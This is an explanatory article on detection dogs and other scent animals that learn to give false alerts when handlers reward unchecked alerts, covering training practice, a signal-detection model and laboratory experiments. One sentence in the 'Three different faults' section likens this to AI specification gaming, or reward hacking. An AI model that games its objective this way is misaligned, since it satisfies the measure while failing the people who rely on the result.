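# Detection Animals That Learn to Alert for Reward Rather Than for the Target

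## How detection animals are trained and paid

People train detection animals to find something by smell and report it. Most are dogs, which search for explosives, drugs, missing people, human remains, insect pests and the droppings of rare wildlife. Pouched rats screen sputum samples for tuberculosis, and pigs hunt for truffles. The substance or odour an animal is trained to find is its target. The animal reports a target with an alert, a trained response such as sitting, freezing, scratching or holding its nose still, and the handler rewards it with food or a game with a toy.

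People use detection animals because they cannot smell the target themselves. *Canine Olfaction* (Kokocińska-Kusiak, Woszczyło and colleagues, 2021) reports that dogs' detection limits are often well below those of sophisticated laboratory equipment. *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs* (Troisi, Mills and colleagues) describes dogs as working in "a sensory domain that their handler cannot fully appreciate". When a dog sits down beside a suitcase, the handler therefore has to decide whether to reward it, often with no independent way of knowing what the suitcase holds. Because rewards strengthen the behaviour they follow, a handler who rewards alerts without checking them may teach the animal that alerting earns a toy whether or not the target is there.

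### From search to reward

Troisi and colleagues divide the work into four tasks. The dog searches an area, locates the target odour, follows it to its source, and alerts only there. The reward comes at the end and has to keep the dog working through all the earlier steps, including long searches that find nothing.

Trainers often build this chain backward, starting with the reward. Guidance for dog handlers from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) gives an example using a clicker. The trainer first clicks and gives the dog a treat, repeating this until the dog links the two. Next, the trainer clicks whenever the dog brings its nose to the odour source, then gradually delays the click so that the dog stays there longer. Last, the trainer waits for something like the desired alert, perhaps the beginning of a sit, and clicks only for closer and closer versions of it. Timing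 is very important because even a short delay between the behaviour and the reward makes it harder for the dog to connect them.

The reward also depends on the handler's judgement. A definition on the website of the US standards institute NIST describes an alert as a characteristic change in behaviour in response to a trained odour, "as interpreted by the handler". The UK Home Office's *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* (2021), which covers private explosives-dog teams, likewise says the handler should weigh the dog's behaviour against the situation and judge whether a threat is present. So the handler rewards what he or she takes to be an alert, and that interpretation can be wrong too.

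### Discrimination training

A dog that has learned to sit at an odour must still learn not to sit elsewhere. This takes discrimination training, in which the trainer rewards alerts to the target and no others. After enough repetitions, the odour becomes a signal that an alert will earn a reward.

Edwards, Giezen and Browne (2022), in *Influences of Indication Response Requirement and Target Prevalence on Dogs' Performance*, used a machine instead of a person to test and reward five pet dogs. The machine presented 17 samples in turn through a port. The target was amyl acetate in water, and the other samples were plain water. To alert, a dog held its nose in the port for a set time. If the sample contained the target, a feeder across the room dispensed kibble; if it did not, nothing happened. A switch beside the port brought up the next sample.

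In the first stage all 17 samples contained the target, so every alert held long enough earned a reward. The trainers later mixed in plain water, at first as 7 of the 17 samples. Each dog had to get at least 80% right on both kinds of sample for six sessions in a row before the trainers faded out the prompts and the researcher left the room. The trainers then shuffled the order, weakened the scent and raised the number of plain-water samples to 10 in 17. Edwards and colleagues remark that dogs in training typically start with a strong bias towards alerting, which is unsurprising because no alert is wrong in their earliest lessons.

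*The Role of Olfaction in Dogs* (Kowalczyk-Jabłońska, Jundziłł-Bogusiewicz and Kaleta, 2026) describes detection training as consistently pairing correct identification with reward. It says that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, plays a central part in strengthening the dog's response to the paired odour. The same mechanism can also strengthen a pairing the trainer did not intend.

### The four outcomes

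Each time a dog examines a place or sample, one of four things happens. The counts below are scaled from the error rates in *A canine model to evaluate the effect of exercise intensity and duration*, an experiment in which half the trials contained the target. By the end of training the dogs missed about 2% of targets and gave false alerts on about 5% of the other trials. Over 200 trials that comes to:

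| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Dog alerts | 98 hits | 5 false alerts |
| Dog does not alert | 2 misses | 95 correct rejections |

An experimenter can fill in all four cells. A handler on a real search sees only whether the dog alerted, which gives the row. The column depends on whether the target is present, which is what the handler brought the dog to find out.

Handlers reward hits but not misses or false alerts. Edwards and colleagues point out that correct rejections usually earn nothing either. The reason is largely practical. An alert is a distinct act that a handler can reward when it happens, whereas an animal that correctly rejects a spot just keeps searching. A dog crossing a room correctly passes over every chair leg and skirting board, and stopping to reward each rejection would make the search impractically slow. The handler would also have to know that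 no target was there.

Laboratories can get round this by treating each correct rejection as a distinct event that they can reward. In the experiment behind the table, a computer gave the dog ten seconds to respond and scored silence as "all clear", which could earn a reward. To keep the hit rate high, the experimenters gradually cut the share of correct rejections they rewarded to 40%, picked at random. Some trainers use a looser method, rewarding a "clear run", a whole search in which the dog correctly found nothing. NPSA lists this as a training option.

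When animals are not rewarded for correct rejections, they lose little but time by giving a false alert. Edwards and colleagues write that "something else must prevent exclusive 'yes' responding". They proposed that the effort of alerting might do this, and tested the idea by lengthening the time a dog had to hold its nose in the port. At four seconds, the dogs correctly rejected 67% of the plain-water samples. At six and a half seconds, they rejected 95% and still found 96% of the targets. Sensitivity, meaning how well the dogs told target from non-target, showed no significant trend, but response bias, their readiness to alert whatever they smelled, did change.

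The study was small and used an easy odour. Some of the early improvement may have been learning, because the dogs did better when the hold later dropped to two or three and a half seconds than they had at four seconds on the first pass. The distinction between sensitivity and bias still matters, since a dog's alerts can become less reliable without its sense of smell getting worse. Signal detection theory addresses how rewards and penalties set a dog's readiness to alert.

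### When nobody knows the answer

In training, somebody knows where the target is, so the handler can give a verified reward, one given only after learning that the target is there. *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* describes an explosives-dog test that used verified rewards. Neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target. The operator watched by video and entered the dog's choice into a computer, which lit a green or a red lamp. The handler stood with his or her back to the dog until the lamp lit, then rewarded the dog if the lamp was green or led it out in silence if the lamp was red.

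Handlers in the field have no signal to confirm that an alert is correct. *Range of detection and naturalistic search performance for spotted lanternfly* describes a trial under similar conditions, in which dogs searched for the insect's egg masses. The evaluator recorded where each handler called an alert but gave no feedback, and handlers could reward the dog whenever they believed an alert was accurate. A reward for an alert that nobody has checked is an unverified reward.

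How serious this is depends on the target. Edwards and colleagues mention dogs that find dead birds and stay beside them, pointing and barking, until the handler walks over. The handler can then look for a bird and reward the dog accordingly. An explosives dog in the UK, by contrast, may never find a real device in its career, according to an NPSA specialist in City Security Magazine's *Explosives Detection Dogs … Capability or Liability?*. The same article recalls the building of the Olympic Park for London 2012, where dogs hired to screen vehicles also screened construction workers and alerted on a few occasions. Investigators found no explosives and could not explain the alerts. The specialist guesses that the dogs had at some point learned other odours as well. Their handlers could not have known whether to reward the dogs or ignore them.

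### Paying in the field

Handlers have three broad policies open to them, and all three have real costs.

One option is to reward every alert. A handler whose letter appears in Leerburg's *I don't reward my dog on a real search* (2011), a page on a dog-training website, describes colleagues who hand over the toy as soon as the dog alerts on a vehicle, before anyone has found drugs. One letter cannot show how common the practice is. The dog is rewarded promptly for every correct alert, but it is also rewarded for every false one. If only one place in a hundred holds a target, a dog with the error rates in the table gives about five false alerts for every correct one, so most of its rewards are for mistakes. Those rates would probably shift somewhat, because Edwards and colleagues found that dogs become less inclined to alert when targets are scarce, but rewarding every alert would encourage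 them to alert more.

The opposite policy is to pay nothing during real searches. NPSA's advice comes close to this, since it tells handlers not to reward an alert on an unknown substance and to resolve the alarm by other means. No false alert then earns a toy, but neither does a hit, and the trained behaviour becomes open to extinction, the weakening of a learned behaviour that no longer brings a reward. NPSA warns that such a dog will "rapidly learn to ignore operational targets" while it may go on alerting perfectly well in training. Dogs can tell the two settings apart by whether the instructor is present, which harness they are wearing, or whether the handler has the ball. (Experimenters have measured this decline in working dogs.)

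NPSA suggests two ways to lessen it. One is to reward only about three-quarters of correct alerts in training, so that the dog is used to unrewarded alerts. The other is to hide a harmless extra target during real searches, such as a few drops of essential oil on cotton wool, which the dog has learned to treat like any other target. Staff know where this "known positive" is, so the handler can safely reward an alert to it. Edwards and colleagues caution, though, that planting a target easily introduces irrelevant scents.

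The remaining option is to reward only alerts that someone has confirmed, which was the letter-writer's rule, "don't reward what you don't know". This works well for some targets, but its first weakness is delay. Searching a car takes time, and the dog does many other things between sitting down to alert and the end of the search. A clicker can bridge the gap between act and reward, but the handler would have to click at the moment of the alert, before knowing whether it was right.

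A correct alert can also go unconfirmed. NIST's *Unconfirmed Alert* entry, in a lexicon of forensic terms, allows for lingering odour that a dog can detect but that neither technology nor direct observation has confirmed. A bag that carried drugs yesterday may smell of them today. NPSA would count a dog's alert to that bag as correct, yet under this policy the dog gets no reward. The tuberculosis rats that Edwards and colleagues discuss face this problem systematically. Trainers reward them only for alerting to samples that a clinic has already found positive. Some of the clinic's negatives come from infected patients whom its microscopes missed, and an alert to one of those earns no reward, although catching such cases is a large part of the reason for using rats. The rats kept working when only some of their correct alerts were rewarded, but their hit rate began to drop when known positives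 fell to 2% of samples.

### Three different faults

The central fault is alert drift, a gradual rise in alerts that do not depend on the target, caused by how handlers reward alerts. The animal may smell as well as ever, but it has been rewarded for alerting often enough that it alerts more readily. The NPSA specialist writes that dogs, like people, "may feel like gaming the system", but drift requires only that rewards follow alerts more reliably than they follow the target. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term specification gaming, or reward hacking, for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what its designer intended.

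A second fault looks similar, but the animal does discriminate and has learned the wrong signal. NPSA gives the example of a dog that nears a hidden training sample, notices its handler getting a tennis ball ready, freezes, and gets the ball. It soon freezes whenever it sees or hears the ball coming out. Animals can also learn to respond to observers falling quiet or looking towards the hiding place, or to the smell of coffee or packaging on a training sample. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to count by tapping a hoof but was responding to tiny movements of the people watching.

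Checking that a target is present before rewarding the animal does not prevent this. In the tennis-ball case there was a sample nearby, and the handler could have confirmed it and still taught the dog to watch the ball. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* points out that on a real search, an alert the handler has unintentionally prompted can cause a needless emergency or an improper search. NPSA's remedy is double-blind training, where nobody present knows whether or where there is a target.

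Taking the target is a different problem from alerting just to get a reward. A truffle pig that eats the truffle has found what its owner wanted, but the pig wants it too, and no rule about when to reward alerts changes that.

The cause of a false alert is rarely clear from the alert alone, and there may be no fault at all. Besides drift and stray cues, NPSA's list of causes includes tired or frustrated dogs that guess, invisible traces left by earlier training, and "nuisance alarms", in which a dog correctly reports an ingredient that a harmless product shares with an explosive. Telling drift from cue-following requires a blank search, which is a search of a place known to contain no target. The handler must have no reason to expect a find, and no observer can know the answer. With the cue removed, a dog that was following it should stop alerting, while a dog whose alerts have drifted should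 continue.

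## What learning theory and signal detection theory predict

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a person or animal decides whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. It separates sensitivity from response bias, which a simple score of right and wrong answers mixes together. Learning theory deals with how rewards change behaviour over time. Together they predict fairly precisely how an animal's alerts change when its handler rewards some of the false ones.

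### Odour evidence and the criterion

Sargisson and McLean (2010), in *The Effect of Reinforcement Rate Variations on Hits and False Alarms*, apply signal detection theory to landmine detection dogs in Angola that work away from the minefield. A worker walks along a stretch of ground, sucking air through a filter, and a dog later sniffs the filters one by one on a carousel. Every filter carries background odour, and filters from mined ground should also carry some odour from the explosive. The amounts vary, so a filter from unmined ground can sometimes smell more like explosive than one from beside a mine.

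Signal detection theory reduces each sniff to one number, x, for how strongly the smell suggests a target. Across many places without a target, the values of x form a bell curve. Across many places with a target, they form a second bell curve, usually assumed to have the same width, with its peak further to the right. The distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the animal's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime". At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the animal can only guess. At higher values the curves are further apart but still overlap somewhat, so the animal will make some mistakes whatever it does.

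Signal detection theory assumes that the animal alerts whenever the strength of its sensory evidence, x, is above a cut-off called the criterion. The animal can choose where to set the criterion, and this position is its response bias. With a lower criterion, the animal detects more targets but also gives more false alerts.

Experimenters cannot see x, but they can work backward from the dog's answers. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas:

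d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alert rate)

criterion = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alert rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, and the criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. The dogs in the exercise experiment found 98% of targets and gave false alerts on 5% of the other trials, so their d' was 3.7 and their criterion was −0.2. They were very good at distinguishing targets from non-targets and slightly biased towards alerting.

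Sargisson and McLean derive a test for whether an animal's criterion or its sensitivity has changed. If the criterion drops, hits and false alerts should both rise, whereas if sensitivity improves, hits should rise and false alerts should fall. Records of hits alone therefore cannot distinguish the two changes.

### The alerting rule

Locke and Robinson note that, for a given sensitivity, one position of the criterion earns the most reward in the long run, and that this position depends on how common targets are and on the value of each outcome. For a search animal, the calculation uses four quantities: r is the value to the animal of the reward for a correct alert, u is the probability that the handler also rewards a false alert, c is the value of moving on without alerting, and P is the probability that a target is present, given what the animal has just smelled and how common targets are.

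If the animal alerts, it earns r when there is a target, which happens with probability P. When there is none, it still earns r with probability u. An alert is therefore worth Pr + (1 − P)ur on average, and it beats moving on when

Pr + (1 − P)ur ≥ c

Solving for P gives the alerting rule:

P ≥ (c − ur) / (r(1 − u))

The rule requires c to be greater than zero, but handlers seldom reward an animal for moving on. Giezen (2018), in *The effect of response requirement and target probability*, explains the problem using the matching law, a well-supported finding that animals divide their responses between options roughly in proportion to the rewards each has brought. If behavior followed that law alone, an animal that earned nothing by moving on would always alert.

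So c has to stand for what the animal saves by not alerting. Part of that is the effort of the alert, which Edwards and colleagues varied by changing the length of the nose hold. They suggest time may also matter, because an animal that spends several seconds on a false alert waits longer for its next reward.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, r = 1 and c = 0.2, so moving on is worth a fifth of a reward. One place in ten holds a target, and d' is 2, which is decent sensitivity but well below the 3.7 above.

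In the first case, the handler never rewards a false alert, so u = 0. By the rule, the dog should alert when P is at least 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. Before sniffing, the odds of a target are 1 to 9, so the smell has to be 2.25 times as likely at a target as at a clean place. With d' = 2, that happens at x = 1.41, measured from the peak of the clean curve. About 72% of the target curve and 8% of the clean curve lie above that point. In a thousand places, the dog finds 72 of the 100 targets and gives 72 false alerts at the 900 clean places, so half of its alerts are correct.

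The same steps give the other rows:

| False alerts the handler pays (u) | Alert when P is at least | Criterion (x) | Hits | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.41 | 72% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 | 83% | 14% | 39% |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.71 | 90% | 24% | 30% |
| 20% | 0 | none | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Sensitivity is 2 in every row, so the dog's ability to smell the target is the same throughout. The only change is how often it is rewarded for a false alert.

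The hit rate rises as the alerts become less reliable. A unit that counted only its finds would see the dog improve from 72 targets to 83 and then 90, and might credit the handler's generous rewards. The decline shows up in the false alerts, which nobody can count accurately on a real search.

The last row also differs in kind from the others. Once ur reaches c, the expected reward for a false alert is enough by itself to make alerting worthwhile, so P no longer affects the decision and neither a better nose nor more targets would help. The tipping point is u = c/r, so it should be higher when alerting takes more effort. This rule simplifies by holding c fixed. If false alerts are rewarded, the next place to search is also worth more to the dog, so moving on quickly becomes a bit more attractive and the real tipping point is probably somewhat higher.

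Prevalence affects when a dog should alert, as long as the threshold is above zero. Suppose no false alerts are rewarded and targets fall from one place in ten to one in a hundred. The dog should still alert once the probability of a target reaches P = 0.20, but the smell now has to be about 25 times as likely at a target as at a clean place. A reward-maximising dog would then find only 27% of targets and alert falsely at about 0.5% of clean places. People show a similar effect when they search for rare things. The dogs that Edwards and colleagues tested also became less inclined to alert as targets grew scarcer, though their task was easy enough that the hit rate held up.

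### How strong the pull is

The example suggests that an animal would often lose little by missing the best criterion. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the sum that the criterion should maximise, which is the payoff of each of the four outcomes weighted by how often it occurs. If the handler rewards a tenth of false alerts, a dog that keeps its old criterion of 1.41 would get 0.251 per place, counting the 0.2 it gets for each place it passes without alerting. Moving to the new criterion of 1.06 would raise that to 0.253, a gain of about 1%. If the handler rewards a fifth of false alerts, switching from the old criterion to alerting everywhere would gain the dog about 9%.

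A handler who occasionally rewards a mistake gives the dog only a weak incentive to change its behavior. The model gives some confidence about which way the dog's alerting will drift, but the predicted size of the drift depends on the dog noticing a very small difference in reward.

### How animals learn a criterion

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion but doesn't explain how an animal would find it. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in four rats. The rats earned water by poking their noses into one of two ports, depending on whether they heard a high or low chord. The experimenters varied how often each kind of chord came up and how often a correct answer earned water, typically keeping each arrangement for ten sessions of about 500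 trials.

In most of the arrangements, the rats' criteria moved in the direction that increased reward, and by the end the rats were collecting about 97% of the maximum their hearing allowed. Four pigeons judging shades of grey for food behaved in much the same way. These results support using a reward-maximising rule as a first approximation. The adjustment took time, since the rats' criteria were closer to the best position in the last sessions of an arrangement than in the first. A working dog that makes a few alerts a week has far less experience to learn from.

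The rats learned from rewards they received and hardly at all from missing ones. In the team's analysis, a reward on the previous trial influenced the next choice about five times as much as a missing reward did. The rats also shifted their criteria most after a reward for a difficult sound, one close to the boundary between high and low. If dogs learn about alerts in the same way, rewarding one false alert would encourage alerting more than leaving one unrewarded would discourage it. Most false alerts should also be to ambiguous smells, where a reward would teach the most. This extrapolates from tasks in which either answer could earn a reward, whereas a search dog normally earns one only by alerting.

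Animals do not always settle near the best criterion. Members of the same team had earlier designed an experiment in which the animals' criteria tended to move away from the one that would earn the most reward. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that people tend to move their criterion too little when one answer earns more reward than the other, while animals can move it too far. A dog that moved its criterion too far would give more false alerts than the worked example predicts.

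Nor is it certain that rewards leave sensitivity alone. When experimenters have paid rats and pigeons for wrong answers, they have sometimes seen measured sensitivity fall too. Sargisson and McLean, who varied how many correct alerts they paid, saw hits rise as false alerts fell, which points to sensitivity and not the criterion. (They were not paying for false alerts, so u stayed at zero.)

The formula also values a reward at r whenever it comes, although a late reward teaches the dog less. A rough correction is to reduce r. If waiting for confirmation halves the reward's effect, the threshold in the worked example doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, and a handler who checks every alert carefully ends up with a more hesitant dog.

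### When alerts go unpaid

A handler who withholds rewards makes correct alerts worth less. Let h be the probability that the handler pays a correct alert. The alerting rule becomes

P ≥ (c − ur) / (r(h − u))

With h = 1, this is the earlier rule. If the handler rewards half of correct alerts and no false ones, the threshold in the example is 0.40. The dog then gives false alerts at 3% of clean places, and its alerts are more trustworthy, with about two in three correct, but it finds only 54% of targets. When the handler rewards a fifth or fewer of correct alerts, an alert is no longer worth making even if the dog is certain.

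Extinction is gradual because the animal has to learn that the rewards have stopped, and how long that takes depends on its history of reward. In *Persistence and resistance to extinction in the domestic dog*, Hall reviews two ideas about this that seem at first to disagree.

Animals rewarded for only some of their responses keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. This is called the partial reinforcement effect, and trainers rely on it when they reward dogs intermittently. The usual explanation is that intermittently rewarded animals find it harder to notice that rewards have stopped. A dog that gets a toy for half its alerts has already had runs of alerts without one, so a missing toy is less unusual to it than to a dog that has always received one.

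The other idea is behavioural momentum theory, which holds that a behaviour is harder to disrupt the more reward the animal has earned in that setting. In the classic experiment, pigeons pecked a key that was sometimes red and sometimes green, and pecking earned more food under one colour than the other. When the experimenters stopped the food, or gave free food between the periods of pecking, the birds kept pecking longer under the colour that had earned more. On this account, more reward should make a dog more persistent.

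Hall reconciles the two by treating the end of rewards as a disruption that is larger when it is more obvious. Going from constant reward to none is a very obvious change, and it can outweigh the benefit of a richer reward history. That history should still help with other disruptions, such as when a dog has just eaten. Trainers therefore can't derive one ideal share of alerts to reward. NPSA's three-quarters is a compromise in which the dog is still rewarded fairly often but gets used to some alerts going unrewarded.

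The setting in which rewards stop also matters. The pigeons' persistence depended on the colour of the key, and a harness or an airport hall could be a similar cue for a working dog. Hall describes real searches as extinction conditions, and adds that handlers withhold rewards there partly to avoid giving them in a dangerous place. Targets are also rare, so even a handler who rewarded every correct alert would seldom give a reward. Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues, in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, note that animals trained where targets are common tend to lose their detection responses in a new setting where targets are rare.

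The animal may also stop searching before it stops alerting, because searching takes effort and is rewarded only through the alert at the end. A dog that trots through a building without sniffing misses targets in places it did not examine, where it never applied its rule for when to alert.

### The dilemma

The denominator of the extended rule contains h − u, the difference between how often the handler rewards correct alerts and false alerts. A handler who cannot tell them apart must reward both equally often, so the difference is zero and the formula no longer works. In that case, if the handler rewards a share q of all alerts, each alert is worth qr whether or not there is a target. The animal does best by alerting everywhere when qr is more than c, and by never alerting when qr is less than c.

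The model predicts false alerts when every alert is rewarded (q = 1) and misses when none is (q = 0). An intermediate value, such as rewarding half of the unconfirmed alerts, does not solve the problem, because no value of q gives the animal a reason to use its nose. Changing q can only switch the animal from one extreme to the other.

Even poor information about the target helps. Suppose a handler rewards 50% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones, perhaps by searching quickly after each alert. In the worked example the threshold is then 0.25, not far from the 0.20 of a handler who always knows whether an alert is correct. Known positives work similarly. The handler rewards only alerts to planted targets, so u stays at zero and h is the share of the animal's finds that are plants. In the example, plants must make up more than a fifth of the targets, or the animal has no reason to alert.

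Most working animals go back to training, where someone knows the correct answers, so few receive only unverified rewards. An animal that cannot tell training from work responds to the average of the rewards in both. Suppose a handler rewards every alert on real searches but only correct ones in training, and nine out of ten of the dog's false alerts happen in training. The dog is then rewarded for a tenth of its false alerts. This is the second row of the table, where 39% of alerts are correct.

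The average no longer protects the handler once the dog learns to tell the two settings apart, because the dog can then follow a different rule in each. In training, where false alerts are never rewarded, it should behave like the dog in the first row. On real searches, where false alerts are always rewarded, it should alert everywhere. The dog would still appear careful in tests held in the training yard.

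## Laboratory experiments on rewarding alerts

The alerting rule predicts more false alerts if a handler sometimes rewards them. The cleanest test would be to reward a set share of trained dogs' false alerts, then change that share while keeping everything else the same. Experimenters have run similar tests with pigeons and rats. With dogs, they have tested the prediction less directly, by giving food on a schedule that did not depend on what the dog had just done.

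### Rewarding wrong answers

Davison and McCarthy (1980), in *Reinforcement for Errors in a Signal‐Detection Procedure*, showed six pigeons a white light that lasted either five or ten seconds. The birds had to peck a left key after the short light and a right key after the long one. A correct peck earned food 70% of the time, and an error at first led to three seconds of darkness. In nine further conditions, the experimenters also gave food for errors, with increasing probability, while still rewarding correct pecks 70% of the time. The birds got fewer pecks right as errors earned food more often.

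Nevin, Olson and colleagues (1975), in *Differential Reinforcement and Signal Detection*, had already found something similar in rats as well as pigeons. When errors earned nothing, changing the probability of reward for correct responses shifted the rats' response bias but did not change their sensitivity, as signal detection theory predicts. When errors also earned rewards, measured sensitivity fell, although the signals had not changed. It fell by a similar amount when the rats could only make or withhold a single response, which is closer to the situation of a dog that can either alert or keep walking.

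Experimenters calculate sensitivity from an animal's answers, so a rat that can see the difference but has stopped acting on it gets the same score as a rat with poor eyesight. If dogs respond like these rats, rewarding false alerts would also make them treat targets and clean places more alike, lowering the measured d', which the worked example held at 2 in every row. Hits would then rise less than the table predicts for the same increase in false alerts, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the dog's sense of smell had worsened.

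In the two-key task, Davison and McCarthy gave food for both kinds of mistake, so the unearned food did not consistently favour either key. But on a real search, handlers do not reward a dog for missing a hidden bomb, so the unearned rewards all push the dog towards alerting.

### Free food in a room with few targets

*A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II* (DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest thing to a direct test in dogs, although the study was designed to find ways to keep dogs searching where targets are scarce. Some handlers give a dog a "toy break" during a long search whether or not it has found anything, and the study tested whether these free rewards help.

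The subjects were 18 mixed-breed dogs from shelters and rescue groups, each with about a month of detection training. A machine blew a smell out of each of three ports. On a target trial, one port carried smokeless powder and the other two carried distractors such as cotton gauze, nitrile gloves or a lemon scent. The dog alerted by holding its nose in a port for four seconds, and a correct alert earned food. When all three ports carried distractors, the dog was supposed to check each one and then keep its nose out for four seconds. The machine scored this as a correct "all clear" but gave no food for it. If the dog had neither alerted nor checked every port within 45 seconds, the trial timed out.

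Each dog worked in two rooms with mirror-image layouts. In the "training" room, 90% of trials contained a target throughout the experiment. The "operational" room started at the same rate, and by the end of that stage the dogs got about 97% of trials right in both rooms. The researchers then cut the share of target trials in the operational room to 10%, or four in each session of 40, for five sessions. Nine of the dogs also began getting free food there at the end of about two-thirds of trials, whatever they had done. The other nine got food only for correct alerts.

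The trials in the operational room then ended as follows:

| | No free food | Free food |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43% | 51% |
| False alert | 8% | 26% |
| Timed out | 49% | 23% |

Scarce targets caused most of the decline in performance. Dogs without free food abandoned nearly half their trials, as the same animals had tended to do in an earlier experiment in the series. Dogs with free food abandoned fewer trials but gave about three times as many false alerts. Neither the difference in correct answers nor the difference in false alerts was statistically significant (p = .08 for false alerts). If free food made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in false alerts at least that large about 8% of the time.

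Dogs given free food may have made some of their extra false alerts simply because they finished more trials, since a dog that has given up cannot alert. Counting only finished trials removes most of that problem. Dogs without free food gave false alerts in about 16% of the trials they finished, and dogs with it in about 34%. These rough figures, calculated from group averages, suggest that the free-food dogs were more willing to alert as well as more willing to take part. For every hundred trials, they finished about 26 more than the other dogs, with about 18 more false alerts and eight more correct answers.

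The researchers found no effect on hits. They report hit rates of 12% without free food and 14% with it, but those numbers are probably a mistake. Targets appeared in a tenth of trials, so overall accuracy should equal a tenth of the hit rate plus nine-tenths of the correct rejection rate. This formula matches the reported accuracy for the other room and for the second experiment, but here it matches only if the hit rates were about 56% and 67%. Even then, the difference would be about two targets per dog, since each dog had only 20 targets in the whole test.

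The dogs rarely missed a target when they searched for it, and most misses were on trials where the dog stopped searching. Dogs with free food never gave an all clear when a target was present, and the other dogs did so on about 3% of target trials.

#### When the food arrived

The timing of the free food seems to have mattered a great deal. The three free-food dogs in the first batch got their food as soon as a trial ended, and they gave false alerts on about 50% of trials, compared with 8% for the control dogs in that batch. The researchers then added a five-second delay for the remaining six free-food dogs, who gave false alerts on 19% of trials, still more than double the rate of their controls.

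Under the alerting rule, free food should not have changed the dogs' behaviour, because it was equally likely after an alert, an all clear or a timeout. The most likely explanation is that the dogs did not compare these chances. Animals tend to repeat whatever they were doing just before a reward arrived. A dog that got a treat after holding its nose at the wrong port for four seconds could easily have learned to do it again, and a five-second gap before the treat would weaken that link.

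Speed may also have played a part. A dog could finish a trial soonest by alerting at the first port it sniffed, whereas an all clear required checking all three and then waiting. A false alert was therefore the quickest way to the next reward, even with the delay. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also cannot show for certain that the delay caused the drop, because it compared three dogs in one batch with six in others, and dogs vary a lot.

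False alert rates varied greatly between dogs. Among the nine that got free food, the rate averaged 26%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so at least one dog must have given false alerts on more than half its trials while others gave far fewer. With so few dogs, a couple of unusual ones could produce most of the effect.

A later stage of the research gives some evidence that the free food was responsible for the false alerts. After several sessions with plentiful targets and no free food, the researchers again cut targets to 10% in the operational room, this time to test whether a tone would keep the dogs searching. The dogs that had previously got free food spent ten days learning that the tone meant food was coming, then heard it without food on about every other trial. These nine dogs gave false alerts on 6% of trials, down from 26% in the same room with equally few targets.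 The control dogs' rate also fell, from 8% to 5%, so practice probably accounts for a small part of the improvement.

The tone itself did not encourage alerting. The dogs gave false alerts on 4.6% of trials with the tone and 7.6% without it, and they timed out slightly more often when it sounded. DeChant and colleagues suspect that the dogs were looking at the speaker instead of the ports. A reminder of food seems to affect alerts much less than food that arrives just after an alert.

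#### How far the result carries over

The researchers also checked whether the dogs had learned to listen for the right valve instead of using the smell. They disconnected the odours for ten trials while the machine clicked its valves as usual, and the dogs' accuracy dropped to about 10%. This showed that the dogs had been using the smell, so their false alerts were not the cue-following seen in some working dogs.

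It is harder to say how large the effect would be on a real search. A handler who rewards unchecked alerts gives the toy only after alerts, which ties the reward to alerting much more tightly than this experiment did and would make the problem worse in the field. But working dogs usually have more than a year of weekly training, and the researchers expect that such dogs might react differently. The dogs in the experiment also moved every day between a room with many targets and one with hardly any, and the contrast may have exaggerated the collapse in searching.

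The experiment also did not show alert drift as a gradual rise in false alerts. When the researchers analysed both groups and both rooms together, false alerts fell over the five sessions. However, timeouts increased over the same period, which gave the dogs fewer chances to make false alerts, and 200 trials in one room may have been too few to show a slow change. The experiment is stronger evidence that unchecked food can quickly increase false alerts in some dogs than that the increase continues to grow.

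### More reward for confirmed finds

An experiment with landmine dogs in Angola suggests that generous rewards are not dangerous in themselves. Sargisson and McLean varied how often six experienced dogs were rewarded for correct alerts, and never rewarded false ones. They could do this reliably because staff had buried the test mines themselves and knew which air filters came from beside a mine. Each dog walked round the carousel alone while its handler stayed out of sight. Between 94% and 99% of the filters came from clean ground.

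The researchers rewarded 20–30% of correct alerts for the first five weeks, 35–50% for the next 17, and 60–75% for the last six. The dogs found more of the positive filters at the middle and high reward rates than at the low one, with no significant difference between middle and high. The false alert rate stayed at a few per cent throughout and did not differ significantly between reward rates. The dogs tended to give fewer false alerts in weeks when they found more targets, and the correlation for the six dogs' average was −0.72. The correlation was negative for every dog but statistically significant for only two.

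Under the alerting rule, more frequent rewards should have raised both hits and false alerts. With the numbers from the worked example, rewarding 70% of hits instead of 25% would lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.29. Four of the six dogs in Angola were biased towards alerting, but the bias weakened as rewards became more frequent. Sargisson and McLean call this counter-intuitive and conclude that more frequent rewards improved the dogs' discrimination. A dog rewarded more often might, for instance, sniff each filter more carefully.

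Practice could also explain the improvement. The reward rate only ever went up, and the experiment began four weeks after the dogs had resumed training following a summer break, so they may simply have been getting better at the job over those months. The levelling off between the middle and high rates fits either explanation. Returning to the low rate at the end would have helped to show which was right. Edwards and colleagues did this when they varied how long their dogs had to hold an alert, going back to two earlier settings to check for effects of order.

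There is some supporting evidence from hens. Edwards and colleagues describe one of their earlier experiments, in which hens pecked to report a visual signal and got nothing for correctly making no report when it was absent. Changing how often a correct report earned food had no critical effect on accuracy or bias. Requiring fewer pecks per report, however, led to more hits and more false alerts.

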